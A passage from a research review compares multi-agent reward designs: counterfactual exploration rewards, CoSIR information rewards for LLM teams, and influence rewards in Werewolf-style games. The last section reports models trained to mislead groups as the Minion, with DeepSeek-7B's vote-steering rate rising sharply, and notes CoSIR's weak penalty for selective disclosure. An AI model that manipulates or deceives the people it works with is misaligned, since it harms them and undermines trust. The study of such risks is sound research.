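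However, the agents that explored most had the plain influence term, which contains no payoff, so the increase in exploration did not come from sharing in another agent's curiosity bonus. The evidence is also thin. It comes from one small game with three training runs per method, and the baselines seem to have had no message channel, so some of the gain may come from the channel rather than the reward.

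Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, address a different problem, which is that agents with separate curiosity bonuses often explore the same places. Their reward compares an agent's new observation $o_t^i$ with its previous one, given what its teammates see now:

$$\ln p(o_t^i\mid o_t^{-i})-\ln p(o_{t-1}^i\mid o_t^{-i})$$

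The previous observation stands for what would have happened if the agent had stayed put. The formula compares the new observation with the previous one and is positive when the new one fits the teammates' observations better. The pointwise information reward instead compares the same event with and without knowledge of the teammates.

The published algorithm reverses this by negating the difference before a softplus function makes it positive, so an agent gets a larger reward when its new observation is the less likely of the two. This suits exploration but contradicts the stated aim of rewarding observations that fit with the team. The estimate also depends only weakly on teammates. A fixed random network compresses each observation to four numbers, and the algorithm counts how often the agent itself has been near the new and old points. The teammates' observations affect only the radius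 within which it counts. The reward is therefore probably closer to a measure of individual novelty than the formula suggests.

The method needs all agents' observations during training but no trained predictor, so it avoids the problem of an outdated $q$. Aydeniz and colleagues tested it with simulated rovers that must observe a target together and are rewarded as a team only at the end of an episode. When a single target required three to six rovers at once, agents with separate novelty bonuses never observed it, but agents with the new reward learned to. The new reward also did better in three games against an opponent. Each result is an average of ten runs.

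In the rover task, the researchers multiplied the new bonus by a target's value whenever a rover came within range of it. They don't describe doing the same for the separate novelty bonuses, so this extra information about the task may account for part of the gap between them. They did not compare the method with any influence reward.

### Scoring evidence by the correct answer

Language-model agents that work as a team often fail to share what each knows. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoSIR, which trains them on a task where a computer can calculate the exact value of every piece of evidence. A table scores four options on five attributes, each as −1, 0 or +1. Two to four agents each see part of the table, discuss it in ordinary language, and must find the option with the highest total.

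From the ratings that agent $j$ has seen or heard, $K_j$, a program computes the probability $P(y\mid K_j)$ that each option $y$ is the best. It considers every complete table consistent with those ratings. The team's surprisal is the sum over agents of $-\log_2 P(y^*\mid K_j)$, where $y^*$ is the option that is really best. A message $M$ from agent $i$ is worth the amount by which it lowers the surprisal of the others:

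$$0.7\sum_{j\ne i}\log_2\frac{P(y^*\mid K_j, M)}{P(y^*\mid K_j)}$$

The factor 0.7 is the usual chance that a listener receives a message. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, surprisal falls by two bits in total and the message is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

This has the same form as the pointwise information reward, $\ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s)-\ln p(a_j\mid s)$, with the correct answer in place of the partner's action:

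| Part of the formula | Pointwise information reward | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scored | The action that the partner took | The correct option |
| Probability on top | Its probability given agent $i$'s action | Its probability after the message |
| Probability below | Its probability averaged over agent $i$'s actions | Its probability before the message |
| Source of the probabilities | A trained predictor | Exact calculation |

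The probability before the message acts as a marginal, because a perfect reasoner's current belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after the next message. Each listener's term is thus the pointwise mutual information between the message and the correct answer. A message that lowers a listener's belief in the right answer could earn a large influence reward, but here it has negative value.

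The final reward differs from the formula to discourage agents from making up ratings. A rating that the speaker has seen or heard earns its value if that is positive and zero otherwise, minus 0.01 for the listeners' time. A rating with no such basis can never earn a positive reward, even if it is true, and a fabricated one loses a further 0.04. A true rating that temporarily misleads listeners loses only 0.01, so the reward does little to stop an agent from presenting true facts selectively.

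The formula measures what a perfect reasoner would conclude from a message, not how the listening model uses it, so CoSIR adds a separate reward for private answers. An agent receives the computed probability of the option it chooses, plus the share of the options' totals that it calculates correctly from the ratings it has. Another reward scores a question by how much a truthful reply would lower the team's surprisal, up to two bits.

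Chen and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-it, and then tested them on seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on. The comparison models trained in the same environment but learned only from whether the team got the right answer. The scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent, average four runs per task:

| Task | Before training | Outcome reward only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
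| HiddenBench (decisions from private facts) | 64.2 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| SILO-BENCH (computing with divided data) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| SplitQA (linking facts from two documents) | 57.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| MathChat (interactive mathematics) | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.5 |
| BenchForm (answering under peer pressure) | 49.8 | 51.8 | 53.1 |
| Einstein Puzzles (joint logic puzzles) | 3.6 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Collaboration Tax (divided tasks) | 35.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 |

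CoSIR raised the average score across the seven tasks by 4.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 3.5 for Qwen3-4B and 4.0 for Gemma, compared with 1.6, 0.2 and 0.4 for the outcome reward. Many of the single-task gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but the direction was the same for all three models on every task. On HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed 74% of their private facts after training, up from 69%. Across the models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored its teammates' input fell from 26% to 23%, but a separate measure of withheld information did not improve.

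These results are the best evidence that an information reward tied to the right answer can teach habits that carry over to other tasks. They don't isolate the effect of the information term, because CoSIR also rewards private answers and gives feedback on individual parts of a message, and Chen and colleagues did not train a version without the surprisal reward. The method also needs a training task with a known correct answer and evidence that a program can weigh, which Chen and colleagues name as the main obstacle to using it on open-ended problems.

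### Rewarding persuasion alone

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side. It separates social reading (working out who is on which side) from social influence (changing how others vote). The influence reward depends on whether the other players' later decisions move towards the result the agent intended, not on a measure of information.

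Training with such a reward can make a model better at misleading a group. In One Night Werewolf, the researchers trained models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the others vote for somebody else. DeepSeek-7B's rate of drawing votes to its chosen target rose by 28.7 percentage points, and its side's win rate rose by 48 points. The gains were much smaller for three of the other four models.

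Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts, without any training, on models playing the honest side in Werewolf:

| Model | Plain prompt | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12% when it was prompted to plan its influence without first working out who the wolves were. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent with wrong suspicions does more damage when it is persuasive. The same prompt helped the other four models, some only slightly. Every model did best when prompted to both identify the wolves and plan its influence.

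They then trained every player on one side with a reward that combined both skills but excluded winning. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 10% to more than 95%. The trained side also won between 72% and 96% of games against nine opposing models. For the honest side, the influence score counted only votes against actual wolves, so persuading others to vote out an innocent player earned nothing. Like CoSIR, this reward requires access to the truth during training.

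The researchers warn that rewarding an agent only for achieving its intended effect on others risks "effective but misaligned influence". They recommend also checking that the agent understands the situation and that the effect serves a legitimate shared goal. The Minion shows that agents can learn such influence through training, but its assigned role was to mislead the others. Zhang and colleagues did not train honest players on influence alone, so the only direct sign that doing so would backfire is one model's drop in the prompt test.
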